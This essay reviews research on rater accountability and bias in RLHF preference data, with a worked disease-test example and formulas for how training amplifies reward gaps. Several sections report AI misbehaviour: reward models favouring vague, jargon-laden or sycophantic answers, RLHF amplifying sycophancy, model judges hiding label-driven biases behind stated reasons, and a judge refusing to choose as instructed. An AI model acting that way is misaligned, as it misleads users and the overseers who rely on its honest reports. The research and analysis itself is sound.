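Academic projects sometimes impose much less accountability. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) used 3,603 raters in five countries, who were instructed to follow their own opinions. The article notes that raters of "preferences" often have to apply somebody else's criteria instead. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 people compared answers to questions they had put to ChatGPT themselves, and could add a note explaining a choice. The researchers still discarded 151 of the 972 judgments because of incomplete pairs, failed attention checks or other abnormal behaviour, but no reviewer could plausibly have told these raters that they were wrong about which answer they wanted.

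### Filtering can change the data when raters don't change their choices

Suppose five raters compare "95%" with "2%" on a scale from −3 (2% is much better) to 3 (95% is much better). Three who have not done the calculation give scores of 2, 2 and 1, and two who have done it give −3 each. The average is −0.2, which rounds to 0, so the record would show no preference.

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) used a rule that gives another result. Three to five people rated each pair, and the researchers kept the three scores that agreed most with each other, then averaged and rounded them. In the example, those scores are 2, 2 and 1, which average 1.67 and round to 2. The record would show a clear preference for the wrong answer, although all five raters reported what they believed.

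Majority voting, which *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) describes as still the dominant way of combining labels, works similarly. If 30% of a large pool of raters would choose "2%", a single rater drawn at random will choose it 30% of the time, a majority vote among three raters 22% of the time, and a vote among five 16%. If 70% of the pool recognises the right answer, a vote among five will choose it 84% of the time. Voting strengthens whichever view is already more common, so it harms the data only on questions that most raters get wrong.

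Discarding whole questions is different from discarding individual labels. *HelpSteer2* kept an item only if raters' helpfulness scores for each answer differed by no more than two points on a five-point scale, which removed about 10% of the data. A rule like this would probably remove the disease question. The reward model would not learn that "95%" is better, but it would lose an example that could have taught it the opposite.

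A project can also remove raters. *Balancing Quality and Variation* (2025) tested three methods that try to identify careless raters by their unusual labelling patterns. On fairly subjective tasks, these methods could remove honest people with minority opinions. They were also poor at catching careless raters, because most of them produced labels statistically similar to those of good raters. The careless raters they could reliably catch tended to follow a fixed pattern.

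#### Does disagreement mean error?

Researchers usually remove outliers in the hope of removing mistakes. In a 2025 study cited by Xu and colleagues, Zhang and others found disagreement in more than 30% of the examples in two preference datasets, one of them HelpSteer2. They attributed fewer than a quarter of those cases purely to error. People also disagree with themselves. When ten participants in the *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* study repeated some of their comparisons three days later, they preferred the same answer only 68% of the time.

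Most direct evidence that filtering removes minority views concerns questions of offensiveness or safety. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) found that most demographic groups considered some material unsafe that the majority had labelled safe, and a majority vote would erase those judgments. *The Consensus Trap* (2026) argues that the usual measures of data quality encourage the removal of minority views, since a team can raise its agreement score by dropping the raters or labels that diverge. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) draws a parallel with the preference data used to train chatbots. These findings don't show that the minority is right more often than the majority, and when a question has a correct answer, a lone dissenter may have caught a mistake or made one.

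Gooding and Mansoor tested whether agreement improves training data. They built training sets of 2,000 comparisons each from the 2020 summary project, with different levels of agreement, and trained a reward model on each set. The model trained on a mixture of agreement levels best predicted raters' choices in new comparisons, ahead of the one trained on the comparisons with the most agreement. The model trained on those with the least agreement was clearly the worst.

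However, the high-agreement model was better at judging factual accuracy. Its scores had a correlation of 0.75 with experts' ratings of whether a summary matched its source, compared with 0.35 for the model trained on the mixture. The mixture-trained model was better at judging whether a summary had picked out the important content, at 0.74 against 0.51. Each training set produced only one model, so some of these differences may be chance. Still, they suggest that raters often agree because one answer contains an error everybody can see, and that a filter that keeps such cases has some value.

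#### Conforming or filtered?

A dataset may have hardly any choices for "2%" because raters conformed or because researchers filtered those choices out. Only the original labels can show which. If they contain many choices for "2%" that the final dataset lacks, filtering removed them. If they contain few, raters may have hidden their view or never held it. The HelpSteer2 researchers first published only average scores but have since released the individual ones, so outsiders can make part of this comparison.

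A project manager who drops raters for low agreement treats agreement as a sign of ability, like the observer in the example of Ann and Ben. Raters who know this have a reason to guess what their colleagues will say and give the same answer. If they do, the original labels would show less disagreement than the raters privately felt.

Keeping every label does not entirely protect unusual views either. Some researchers train models to predict each rater's labels separately, but *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (2026) found that these models predict people with popular opinions better than those with unpopular ones.

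### When the rater is a model

Language models now do much of the rating. Song (2026), in *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models*, describes a shift from human raters to model judges, which are cheaper and more consistent, but gives no figure for their share. In one early project, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, collected about 71,000 judgments from a model and 6,000 from people, so the model supplied 92%. They trained their reward models only on the model's judgments. A single academic project is weak evidence about commercial practice, where developers disclose too little for outsiders to calculate the share.

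People still do this work. Besides Mercor's contractors, Google alone may rely on as many as 12,000 AI workers, according to an estimate reported by The Nation (2025). But some people now write detailed criteria for good work, as Katya did on her first project. According to 凤凰网, developers pay professionals to do this in fields where, unlike in programming, a computer can't run the answer to see if it works. A professional's view of what is defensible could then enter training through the criteria, even if she never chooses between two answers.

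Model judges can perform much like human raters. In Dubois and colleagues' tests, a pool of simulated raters matched the human majority 65% of the time, compared with 66% for a human. Agreement was lower in the *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* study, where a model judge predicted users' clear preferences between answers to their own questions only 59.6% of the time. Song also lists biases that researchers have found in model judges, including preferences for longer answers, the answer that comes first, and the output of related models.

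A model that rates answers has no pay or job to lose, but it may still have learned to play safe. Dubois and colleagues found that ChatGPT sometimes refused to pick a winner, with replies such as "Neither is better, this depends on personal preferences", even though they had told it to choose. They fixed this partly by making words like "Neither" and "Both" less likely to appear in its output. This produced usable labels but hid the cases in which the model would otherwise have hedged.

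#### Asking the judge for reasons

A developer can easily ask a model judge to explain itself, and doing so sometimes changes its verdicts. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) normally had judges write a detailed explanation before deciding. When judges gave only a verdict, performance generally worsened on the easier test set. On the harder set, weaker models often became much worse, while a few of the strongest stayed stable or improved slightly. The measures included consistency, such as whether the answer a judge preferred in a direct comparison also got the higher score when the judge rated each answer separately. Consistency doesn't establish accuracy, since a judge that always chose "95%" would also be consistent.

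Giving reasons can also make an AI judge's verdict look more certain than it was. A model assigns a probability to each possible verdict, and *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) found that reasoning step by step before judging concentrates these probabilities on fewer verdicts. A judge that would have split 60 to 40 between two answers might end up at 95 to 5. The paper shows that this can be harmful, because a developer who uses the whole spread of probabilities can no longer see that the verdict was uncertain.

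Writing out reasons could well help with the disease question, because a model that does the calculation before giving its verdict may find that 2% is right. Such a model resembles the people in Tetlock's experiment who listed their thoughts before stating an opinion. A model asked to justify a verdict it has already given would be closer to those who stated their opinion first.

Like a person, a model may explain a verdict without mentioning what influenced it. *The Silent Judge* (2025) attached labels to answers and swapped the labels. The model judges favoured an answer when its label gave the date as 2025 instead of 1950, and preferred answers labelled as human-written to those labelled as model-written. The paper's title calls this bias "unacknowledged". A reviewer who read only the judges' stated reasons could miss that the label had changed the verdict.

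## Do raters reward familiar, well-sourced or hedged answers?

Raters tend to favour familiar wording when they consider two answers equally correct. Their preferences about citations are mixed, and they seem to dislike answers that are vague or express doubt, contrary to what one would expect if accountable raters favour hedging. The studies behind these findings did not compare accountable raters with unaccountable ones, so they do not show whether accountability causes these preferences.

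### Familiar wording

Researchers can use a base model, a language model trained on a vast amount of text but not yet on raters' choices, to measure how familiar a text is. The model assigns a probability to each next token (a word or piece of a word), and these probabilities show how typical a whole answer is. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) used this measure to look for typicality bias, a preference for text with a higher probability under a base model when correctness is equal.

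They assumed that the reward a rater gives an answer has three parts:

r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α log π_ref(y | x) + ε(x)

Here x is the question, y is the answer, and r_true is how well the answer does its job. The next term is a weight α times the logarithm of the probability that the base model gives the answer, and ε is noise. If α is above zero, the more typical of two equally good answers gets the higher reward.

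To estimate α, they used the HelpSteer dataset, whose raters scored each answer for correctness and overall helpfulness. They formed 6,874 pairs in which two answers to the same question had the same correctness score. They then used logistic regression to estimate how much a difference in average log-probability per token changed the odds that an answer had the higher helpfulness score. They repeated this with all 28,283 pairs, adjusting for differences in correctness.

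| Base model | Pairs | α (standard error) | Odds multiplier per standard deviation | Rise in chance of winning, from 1 SD below to 1 SD above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | Equally correct | 0.57 (0.07) | 1.42 | 17 points |
| GLM 4.5 | Equally correct | 0.65 (0.07) | 1.47 | 19 points |
| Llama 3.1 405B | All | 0.46 (0.05) | 1.80 | 28 points |
| GLM 4.5 | All | 0.49 (0.05) | 1.83 | 29 points |

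A multiplier of 1.42 means that an answer one standard deviation more typical than its rival would get the higher helpfulness score about 59% of the time. The full set has a larger multiplier, despite its smaller α, because its answers differ more in how typical they are.

The effect is far too consistent to be chance, but it may not all be bias. Clear, grammatical prose is both more probable and more helpful than muddled prose. Two answers with the same correctness score can differ in clarity, and the regression would count a preference for the clearer one as typicality bias.

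HelpSteer's raters were fairly accountable, since at least two people reviewed each rating. But reviewers checked everyone, so there is no unaccountable group for comparison. Zhang and colleagues offer four psychological explanations. People tend to like what they have seen before, to think things are likelier when they come to mind easily, to believe text more when it is easy to read, and to scrutinise information less when it fits what they already believe. All four could affect someone rating answers alone.

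The team also tested four other datasets, using 2,500 pairs from each and five smaller base models. The preferred answer was the more typical one in 51.6% to 61.7% of pairs, compared with 50% expected by chance. This evidence is weaker because most of these datasets lack separate correctness scores, so the preferred answer may have been more typical simply because it was better. One of the four, UltraFeedback, contains GPT-4's judgments instead of people's, and its figures (57.5% to 60.2%) are about as high as those for the human ratings in HelpSteer2 (56.2% to 60.8%). GPT-4 had no reviewer to satisfy, so a preference for typical text evidently does not require one, though GPT-4 could have learned the preference from people who had reviewers to satisfy.

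#### Why a tie-breaker is not enough

When two answers are equally correct, familiarity serves only as a tiebreaker. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, raters still consistently preferred one answer in 45.5% of pairs with the same helpfulness score. If familiarity decides such choices, models trained on them may produce more uniform answers, though not necessarily wrong ones.

To show that raters prefer "95%" to "2%" in the disease question, a study would have to find that familiarity outweighs correctness. In the regression on all pairs, this happens when

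α × (advantage in typicality) > δ × (advantage in correctness),

where δ is the weight on correctness. Zhang and colleagues report α but not δ, so their results don't reveal how wrong a familiar answer could be before raters rejected it.

Even if we knew δ, we could not tell how much raters favor familiar text, because the correctness scores came from the raters. A rater who believes the answer is 95% would give "95%" a high correctness score and "2%" a low one, and the regression would attribute her preference to correctness. If familiar text also seems truer to raters, their correctness scores already include some of the bias, and comparing answers with equal scores would hide it.

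Typical text also differs from a conventional answer. Suppose two answers to the disease question are 50 tokens long and identical except for the figure, and a base model assigns "95%" fifty times the probability of "2%". The natural logarithm of 50 is about 3.9, which averages to 0.078 per token. Multiplying by an α of 0.57 gives 0.045, which raises the conventional answer's chance of winning from 50% to only about 51%. The measure mostly captures how an answer is written, and an answer of "2%" can also be written in ordinary prose.

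### Familiar and wrong, or unusual and right?

One study sets familiarity against correctness, but with images. Roy, Bhatia and Eger (2026), in *Prototypicality Bias Reveals Blindspots in Multimodal Evaluation Metrics*, examined the automatic measures that developers use to judge whether an AI-generated picture matches its prompt. In one example, the prompt describes an unspecified animal beside a pond, with a single small branch behind it. The correct picture shows a cockroach and one branch. The other shows a cat, which is a more familiar example of an animal, but gets the branch wrong.

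They built 45,400 pairs like this, showing animals, objects or people. In the pairs showing people, the "familiar" picture matches a social stereotype. Six annotators, all researchers or master's graduates, judged 900 of the pairs, choosing the picture that better matched the prompt or saying that neither did. The table shows the percentage of pairs for which the annotators' majority vote and each of several automatic judges picked the correct picture.

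| Judge | Animals | People | Objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of annotators | 91% | 86% | 82% |
| PickScore, trained on human preferences | 32% | 34% | 31% |
| HPSv2, trained on human preferences | 25% | 38% | 38% |
| ImageReward, trained on human preferences | 52% | 48% | 62% |
| CLIPScore, trained to match pictures with text | 25% | 28% | 32% |
| GPT-5, told to judge only correctness | 56% | 51% | 54% |

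PickScore and HPSv2, two reward models for pictures trained on people's choices, scored the familiar wrong picture higher about two-thirds of the time. CLIPScore did just as badly without learning from such choices, so a reward model can score the familiar picture higher even if its raters did not prefer it.

The annotators' results count against the idea that people generally prefer a familiar wrong answer to an unusual right one. But the right answer was easy to choose, because the annotators judged only how well a picture matched the prompt and could see whether it contained one branch or two. The mistake also had nothing to do with what made the picture familiar. Someone who chooses "2%" has to accept that the figure she expected is wrong, but choosing the cockroach doesn't require giving up a belief about cats.

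Roy and colleagues did not vary how accountable the annotators were. An audience would probably have made little difference, because anyone could defend the correct picture by pointing to the branch. A version with text would be more informative if the right answer took some effort to verify, like the three lines of arithmetic.

### Citations as ready-made reasons

A rater who can't decide between two answers may notice that one has better sources. That is an easy reason to give for choosing it, and a reviewer can accept "it cites its sources" without knowing the subject. Choosing the better-sourced answer also lets her share responsibility with somebody else. In the first malpractice experiment, mock jurors judged a doctor less harshly for an unusual dose if an AI system had recommended it, and a published article could protect a rater in a similar way.

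Citations can support unconventional answers too. A reference to Gigerenzer and Hoffrage's work would make "2%" much easier to defend. But a widely held view usually has more sources behind it, so a rater who counts references would tend to favour it. These are inferences from the reason-based account, since no experiment described so far has tested whether accountable raters rely more on citations.

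Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, measured how citations relate to people's choices between AI answers to scientific questions. They used 12,249 comparisons made by 102 researchers in the SciArena dataset, and 169 from ResearchQA, which drew on 31 annotators with doctoral-level training.

They counted each answer's citations and also measured how diverse they were, using the formula

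diversity = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the share of the answer's citations that go to source i. An answer that cites four sources once each scores 2, while one that cites the same source four times scores 0. An answer that cites one source three times and another once scores 0.81. The measure therefore separates citing widely from citing often.

The table shows the percentage-point change in a person's chance of choosing an answer for each standard deviation by which that answer exceeded its rival on a feature. The estimates come from a regression that controls for the other features.

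| Feature | SciArena | ResearchQA |
|---|---|---|
| More diverse sources | +1.8 | +11.7 |
| More citations in total | −3.5 | −6.5 |
| More mismatches between the text and the reference list | Not measured | −10.1 |
| Longer answer | −1.2 (not significant) | +21.4 |

People preferred answers with more varied sources but fewer citations overall. They showed no significant preference for older or newer articles. In SciArena, increasing source diversity by one standard deviation would raise an answer's chance of winning from 50% to only about 52%. The ResearchQA effects are larger, but they come from few comparisons, all between the same two language models.

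Hou and colleagues stress that these are correlations. An answer with varied sources may be better in ways the regression didn't account for, and one with too many references may be tiring to read. Every answer in the analysis contained citations, so the results don't show whether raters prefer an answer with sources to one without. That comparison matters most here because having any source at all may be what makes an answer easy to defend.

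#### Did the raters check the sources?

The raters could open the cited sources, but the analysis does not measure whether they did. They penalised mismatches between the citations in the text and the reference list, which suggests some care, but a rater can spot a missing reference without opening any source. Hou and colleagues warn that even experts may fall back on "lazy or heuristic assessments of citation quality".

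The regressions include no measure of accountability either. Its effect probably depends on how the reviewer checks the rater's work. A rater who expects her reviewer to open the sources has a good reason to open them first, but if she expects the reviewer only to notice that sources are cited, a respectable-looking list is enough to justify her rating.

Hou and colleagues also gave the comparisons to four language models acting as judges, none of which could open the sources. On SciArena, the models favoured diverse citations more strongly than people did. One standard deviation more diversity had an effect of 5.2 to 7.5 points, depending on the model, compared with 1.8 points for people. On ResearchQA, the models, unlike people, did not penalise mismatched citations.

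The team damaged the reference list of one answer in each ResearchQA pair, without changing its text, to find out what the model judges were responding to. The table shows how much the judges' preference for that answer fell.

| Change to the reference list | Fall in preference |
|---|---|
| Future publication years, wrong past years or scrambled titles | 5.9 to 20.1 points, depending on the change and the judge |
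| Web addresses swapped between references | 2.0 to 4.0 points, significant for two of the four judges |

Swapped addresses would most hinder a reader trying to check a source, but they affected the judges least. Every judge penalized wrong past years more than future years, even though a future publication date is obviously impossible. The judges clearly noticed the reference lists, but there is little reason to think they assessed whether a reader could use them. Hou and colleagues leave open how far the judges responded to the validity of the citations. They did not run the test on people, so it is unknown whether people would overlook the same problems.

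People and models differ more sharply in how they respond to links. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4 Turbo 200 pairs of answers that were identical except for a link in one. It preferred the answer with the link 87% of the time, counting each tie as half a win. In nearly 50,000 human votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers to their own questions, about 1.2% of winning answers and 1.1% of losing ones contained links.

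Arena voters have no reviewer to satisfy, so they gain little from having a reason that would impress one. They are nearly indifferent to links, which fits the idea that sources appeal more to accountable raters. But many of them may have asked questions where a link was no use.

### Confident, uncertain and vague answers

Earlier evidence suggests that raters prefer confident answers to hesitant ones. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, found that people asked to identify errors were less likely to notice factual errors in more assertive answers. Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, found that datasets of human preferences used in training were biased against text that expressed uncertainty. Leng and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, found that reward models favoured answers with high stated confidence,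 regardless of quality. None of these studies varied accountability. Xu and colleagues, citing Kaufmann and others, add that the comparison format itself tends to favour assertive answers.

This counts against the claim about hedging, but less directly than it seems. "I'm not certain, but I think it is about 2%" expresses doubt without being evasive. A rater who marks it down for sounding unsure is penalising candour. That is a different mistake from rewarding evasion, and the same rater might well dislike evasion too.

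*From Lists to Emojis* is sometimes relevant to confidence too, because it reports that both people and GPT-4 preferred an affirmative tone. The difference among people was small, with 7.3% of winning Arena answers having such a tone compared with 6.5% of losing ones. An affirmative tone also differs from a confident claim, since an answer can agree cheerfully and then avoid the question. The other preference models in the study chose the affirmative version anywhere from 21% to 85% of the time.

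#### Broad answers that say little

The closest evidence on evasion comes from Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*. They define vagueness as making broad statements that touch on many aspects of a topic without giving details. In their example, a specific answer says that exercise reduces visceral fat, which lowers inflammation and the risk of diabetes, while a vague one says that exercise helps with weight, supports health and enhances well-being.

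A vague answer to the disease question might be that the meaning of a positive result depends on the test's accuracy, how common the disease is, and the patient's circumstances. This answer contains nothing false and sounds well informed, but it doesn't give the chance of having the disease. It doesn't even indicate whether that chance is high or low, as "probably high, but it depends" does.

The researchers took 100 questions about language-technology research and had a language model make an answer to each one vaguer. The model then made the vague version specific again, at roughly the same length. Because both versions are rewrites, a difference between them is less likely to come from the rewriting itself.

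Four reward models chose the vague version about 61% of the time, while people chose it much less often. The reward models and the majority of human judges disagreed on more than half the pairs. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that reward models may learn to favour vague answers because raters penalise them less, since vague statements are harder to prove false. Accountable raters might be expected to favour hedging for a very similar reason. But Bharadwaj and colleagues did not test this explanation, and the people in their experiment preferred specific answers.

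Those people were three of the authors, who judged the vagueness pairs themselves because the questions required specialist knowledge. They had already described a preference for vague answers to scientific questions as a clear flaw. Their judgments are good evidence that the reward models favoured answers an expert would reject, but little evidence of what an ordinary rater would choose.

#### Raters who had to justify their choices

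For the other features, Bharadwaj and colleagues hired raters through Prolific, an online service that recruits research participants. The raters had to justify every choice in writing, and the instructions warned that the researchers could not accept submissions without enough detail. The raters therefore expected someone to evaluate their reasons, which makes them more clearly accountable than most raters in published studies.

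The raters chose the padded version of an answer 33.7% of the time and the version full of jargon 20.9% of the time, compared with 60.1% and 47.5% for the reward models. Padding and jargon can make an answer look thorough or expert, but these raters evidently did not think that was reason enough to choose it. They chose answers with more structure, such as lists, about as often as the reward models, which chose them 89.5% of the time. Better organisation is an easy justification to write, though a list can also be easier to read.

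As a rough comparison, in a sample of 2,500 pairs from the reward models' training data, the answer with jargon was chosen 54.4% of the time when only one of the two contained it. The Prolific raters could have chosen jargon so much less often because they had to write a justification, and "needlessly technical" is an easy criticism to make. But the experiment also isolated the jargon from everything else, which Bharadwaj and colleagues think may have made it more noticeable. The questions also differed, and not all the labels in the training data came from people.

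This would have been a direct test of accountability if half the Prolific raters had been exempted from writing justifications. Without that comparison group, the results show only that accountable raters can resist some kinds of impressive but empty text.

These studies cover different kinds of qualification, and the table applies the distinctions to the disease question.

| Possible answer | What it does | Closest evidence |
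|---|---|---|
| "It is definitely 2%" | Commits to a figure and sounds certain | Hosking and colleagues: people noticed fewer errors in assertive answers |
| "I'm not certain, but about 2%" | Commits to a figure and expresses doubt | Zhou and colleagues: people's choices were biased against uncertainty |
| "About 2% in the general population, more with symptoms" | Commits to a figure and says what would change it | None of these studies |
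| "Probably high, but it depends" | Leans one way but commits to little | None of these studies |
| "It depends on the test, the disease and the patient" | Lists relevant topics and gives no figure | Bharadwaj and colleagues: reward models favoured vague answers, the authors did not |

The evidence does not cover hedged answers or accurately qualified ones, although these are the two kinds a developer would most want to tell apart.

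### Would an audience change this?

Accountability could reverse raters' usual dislike of hedging. Someone choosing for herself wants an answer she can use, so "it depends" is a nuisance. Someone who expects a review also has to consider how her choice might look if it's wrong. A reviewer can point to a wrong figure, but will find it harder to prove that "probably high, but it depends" is mistaken. For a similar reason, Simonson's psychology students expected less criticism for choosing a middle option. On this view, raters prefer assertive answers when they have little to fear, so that preference is weak evidence of how they behave under review.

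Accountability could also leave raters' dislike of hedged answers intact or even strengthen it. A reviewer can tell that an answer has not answered the question without the knowledge needed to spot a wrong figure. If the guidelines ask for helpfulness, the reviewer can easily object that a hedged answer is unhelpful. In Tetlock's experiment, people who faced an audience with unknown views did not clearly shift their political opinions towards the middle, even though hedging would have been an easy way to avoid disagreement.

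A simple calculation shows what the disagreement turns on. Suppose a rater is choosing between "2%" and a hedged answer. She thinks there is a probability q that her reviewer will accept "2%". If the reviewer rejects it, she loses one point. If she picks the hedged answer, she always loses u points for choosing something unhelpful. The hedged answer is safer for her when

u < 1 − q.

If q is 0.6, she loses 0.4 points on average by choosing "2%". The hedged answer is better for her if the reviewer deducts 0.3 points for it, and "2%" is better if he deducts 0.5. Both views of accountability can therefore be right, for different reviewers. A reviewer who reads the arithmetic raises q, which gives her a reason to choose the correct answer. One who looks only at her choice and expects "95%" lowers q, and the hedge may then be safer even if he penalises it fairly heavily.

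A nervous rater can also hedge the rating itself, without favoring a hedged answer. Bharadwaj's Prolific raters could declare a tie, and a rater using a scale from −3 to 3 can give a slight preference instead of a strong one. If accountable raters protect themselves this way, the dataset will contain weaker preferences for correct but unusual answers, but no added preference for hedged ones. A study that recorded only which answer won would not detect the weaker preferences.

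An accurately qualified answer should do well with an accountable rater if her reviewer knows the subject, because she can defend both the figure and the qualification. But if the reviewer dislikes any sign of doubt, or the guidelines treat every qualification as hedging, she has the same reason to reject it as to reject "it depends".

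## How far can training magnify a small preference for the defensible answer?

In theory, a ten-point difference in raters' choices can determine whether a model usually gives the right answer or almost never does. The evidence from real models is less clear. Researchers have found reward models with preferences that people do not share, and models whose answers became narrower during training, but nobody has traced either to raters' accountability.

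### A rater with two motives

A simple model helps to separate the effects. It is an invented illustration, and no study has measured its quantities. Suppose a rater scores each answer by

score = κq + λj,

where q is the answer's quality and j is its justifiability. The weight κ (kappa) stands for care. When it is high, real differences in quality have a large effect on her score. The weight λ (lambda) stands for defensiveness, or how much she favours an answer because she could easily defend it. (Zhang and colleagues' estimate of typicality bias used a formula of the same shape, with the probability of the wording in place of justifiability.)

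In the disease question, "2%" is better than "95%" but harder to defend. Its lead in the rater's scores is

reward gap = κ × (advantage in quality) − λ × (deficit in justifiability).

The correct answer loses when its weighted deficit in justifiability is larger than its weighted advantage in quality.

Accountability could raise both weights. In Quinn and Schlenker's study, participants who expected to explain themselves and wanted to be accurate behaved as if κ had risen. The manager who hired the weaker internal applicant had a high λ. If a review system doubled both weights, the same answer would still win, by twice the margin.

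Care helps only if the rater can recognise quality. A rater who never does the calculation has a κ near zero on this question, however conscientious she feels. A rater who is convinced that the answer is 95% thinks the wrong answer is the better one, so caring more about quality would make her favour it more strongly, unless caring more also led her to check.

### From the rater's score to the model's answer

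Suppose the reward model reproduces these scores exactly. Training then looks for a set of probabilities that earns a high average reward without moving the language model too far from where it started. In symbols, it maximises

Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) ln[π(y) / π₀(y)].

Here y is a possible answer, r(y) is its reward, π₀(y) is the probability that the starting model gives it, and π(y) is its probability after training. The sum on the left is the average reward. The sum on the right, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, measures how far training has moved the model, and β sets how heavily the developer penalises that movement.

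At the best solution, shifting a little probability from one answer to another cannot raise the total. The quantity r(y) − β ln[π(y) / π₀(y)] must therefore be the same for every answer, which gives

π(y) = π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) ÷ Z,

where exp(x) means e to the power x and Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, use the same result, although their β is the inverse of this one. With only two answers, Z cancels out:

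odds after training = odds before training × exp(reward gap / β).

The table gives three hypothetical cases in which the starting model answers "2%" 30% of the time and "95%" otherwise, β is 0.1, and the correct answer's advantage in quality is 0.4. The column on raters uses the Bradley–Terry model, the usual assumption in reward modelling, in which the share of raters who choose an answer is 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−reward gap)).

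| κ | Weighted advantage in quality | Weighted deficit in justifiability | Reward gap | Raters who choose "2%" | Model's answers that are "2%" after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | +0.2 | 55% | 76% |
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.6 | −0.2 | 45% | 5% |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.6 | +0.2 | 55% | 76% |

With the smaller deficit, the correct answer's odds grow from 0.43 to 3.2, a factor of e² (about 7.4), which gives it a 76% chance. With the larger deficit, the odds shrink by the same factor. Doubling κ while keeping the larger deficit brings the chance back to 76%, so raters can be quite defensive without doing harm if they are also careful enough.

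The percentages depend heavily on β. With β at 1, the model would give the correct answer 34% of the time with a gap of +0.2 and 26% with a gap of −0.2, both close to the 30% it started with. With β at 0.05, the figures would be 96% and under 1%. Real training also stops before it reaches the ideal solution, so these figures illustrate the mechanism and do not predict what a particular model will do.

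A hedged answer can benefit in the same way. Suppose the starting model says "it depends" 10% of the time, and this answer earns 0.3 more reward than any other. That gap requires only about 57% of raters to prefer the hedged answer in each comparison, but after training the model would give it 69% of the time.

#### The starting model matters too

An answer that most raters prefer can still be rare after training if the starting model seldom gave it. If the starting model said "2%" only 1% of the time, a reward gap of +0.2 would raise that to only 7%. "2%" would become the more common answer only if the gap exceeded 0.46, which corresponds to about 61% of raters choosing it.

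A correct answer can also survive training because the starting model already gives it almost every time. Shapira and colleagues show that, when a response either has a trait or lacks it, training changes the share of responses with the trait in proportion to p(1 − p), where p is the starting share. This product is close to zero when p is near 0 or 1 and largest when p is one half, so the danger is greatest on questions where the starting model gives either answer about equally often. A model that answered "2%" 99.9% of the time before training would still do so 99.3% of the time after training with a reward gap of −0.2.

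Developers can also use a reward model without further training, by generating several answers and keeping the one with the highest reward. Suppose the 30% model makes four attempts. If the reward model scores "95%" even slightly higher, the developer keeps "2%" only when all four attempts give it, which happens less than 1% of the time. If it scores "2%" slightly higher, one correct attempt is enough, and the chance of keeping the right answer is 76%. The size of the difference in scores doesn't matter, because the developer uses only the ranking.

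### Why more raters do not remove a shared bias

Averaging scores from more raters reduces random error (quadrupling the number of raters halves it), but it does not reduce the bias toward easily justified answers if every rater expects a similar audience and reacts to it in a similar way.

When 45% of raters choose "2%", that share would typically vary by about five points in a sample of 100 raters, so "2%" could easily win by chance. In a sample of 10,000, it would vary by half a point, and "95%" would almost certainly win. The larger sample lets the developer be more confident about what raters prefer, even though they prefer the wrong answer.

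Having raters answer to different audiences would help more. Suppose half answered to reviewers who read the arithmetic, so that "2%" was no harder to defend than "95%", while the rest still faced the deficit of 0.6. The average gap would then be about +0.1, and the trained model would give the correct answer slightly more than half the time.

### Do reward models exaggerate what raters prefer?

In the calculations above, the reward model reproduces the raters' preferences accurately, and all the magnification comes afterwards. Bharadwaj and colleagues looked for exaggeration in the reward model itself. For each pair of rewritten answers, they measured the difference in length, list structure, jargon, sycophancy or vagueness, and calculated how strongly that difference correlated with which answer was preferred. Averaged over the five features, the correlation was +0.36 for reward models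 and −0.12 for people, so the reward models tended to favor features that people slightly disfavored.

The researchers suggest that standard training magnifies subtle patterns in the data, but the two correlations alone cannot establish this. The −0.12 correlation comes mostly from Prolific raters who had to write justifications, not from the people whose choices trained the reward models. The training data are a better comparison. Answers with jargon won more often in those data than with the reward models in the experiment, so the reward models may simply have learned a preference for jargon that the Prolific raters did not share.

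The reward models' preference for list structure looks more like magnification. In the training data, an answer with list structure beat one without it 65.5% of the time, while in the experiment the reward models preferred the structured answer 89.5% of the time. But the Prolific raters preferred structure about as much as the reward models did.

Training would magnify the preference even if the reward model had learned it perfectly. Raters who prefer structured answers 65.5% of the time still choose the other answer in about a third of cases. But a perfect reward model will score the structured answer higher whenever the two are otherwise equal, so picking the answer with the higher score will favor the structured one every time.

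Bharadwaj and colleagues also changed the reward models' preferences by changing their training data. After they added 1,000 pairs in which a deliberately vague answer lost, the models' preference for vague answers fell by about 30 points (95% confidence interval 17 to 43), with almost no loss on a general test of quality. The same method worked less well for structure and sycophancy, where the models' disagreement with people rose slightly.

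Shapira and colleagues tested the later step, from reward to behaviour, for sycophancy. They measured whether the reward was higher for responses that agreed with a user's false belief than for responses that corrected it. Such gaps were common, and their direction predicted whether the model became more or less sycophantic. The theory in their paper also implies that training can amplify a bias already in the reward but doesn't create one.

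Sycophancy resembles a preference for conventional answers, since both favour what somebody already believes. But a user's belief is usually visible in the question, whereas a reward model would have to infer a reviewer's expectations from many choices. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) also starts from the premise that training can absorb and amplify raters' biases, and applies it to biases with a different trigger from sycophancy. Training could amplify raters' defensiveness towards a reviewer in the same way if that defensiveness shifted enough choices in the same direction.

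### When minority answers disappear

Training with even a perfect reward model can produce a language model that ignores a large minority of raters. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, give the example of two responses, one preferred by 51% of raters and the other by 49%. A model trained only to maximise reward would always give the slightly more popular response. They use the term "preference collapse" for extreme cases, in which training virtually disregards minority preferences.

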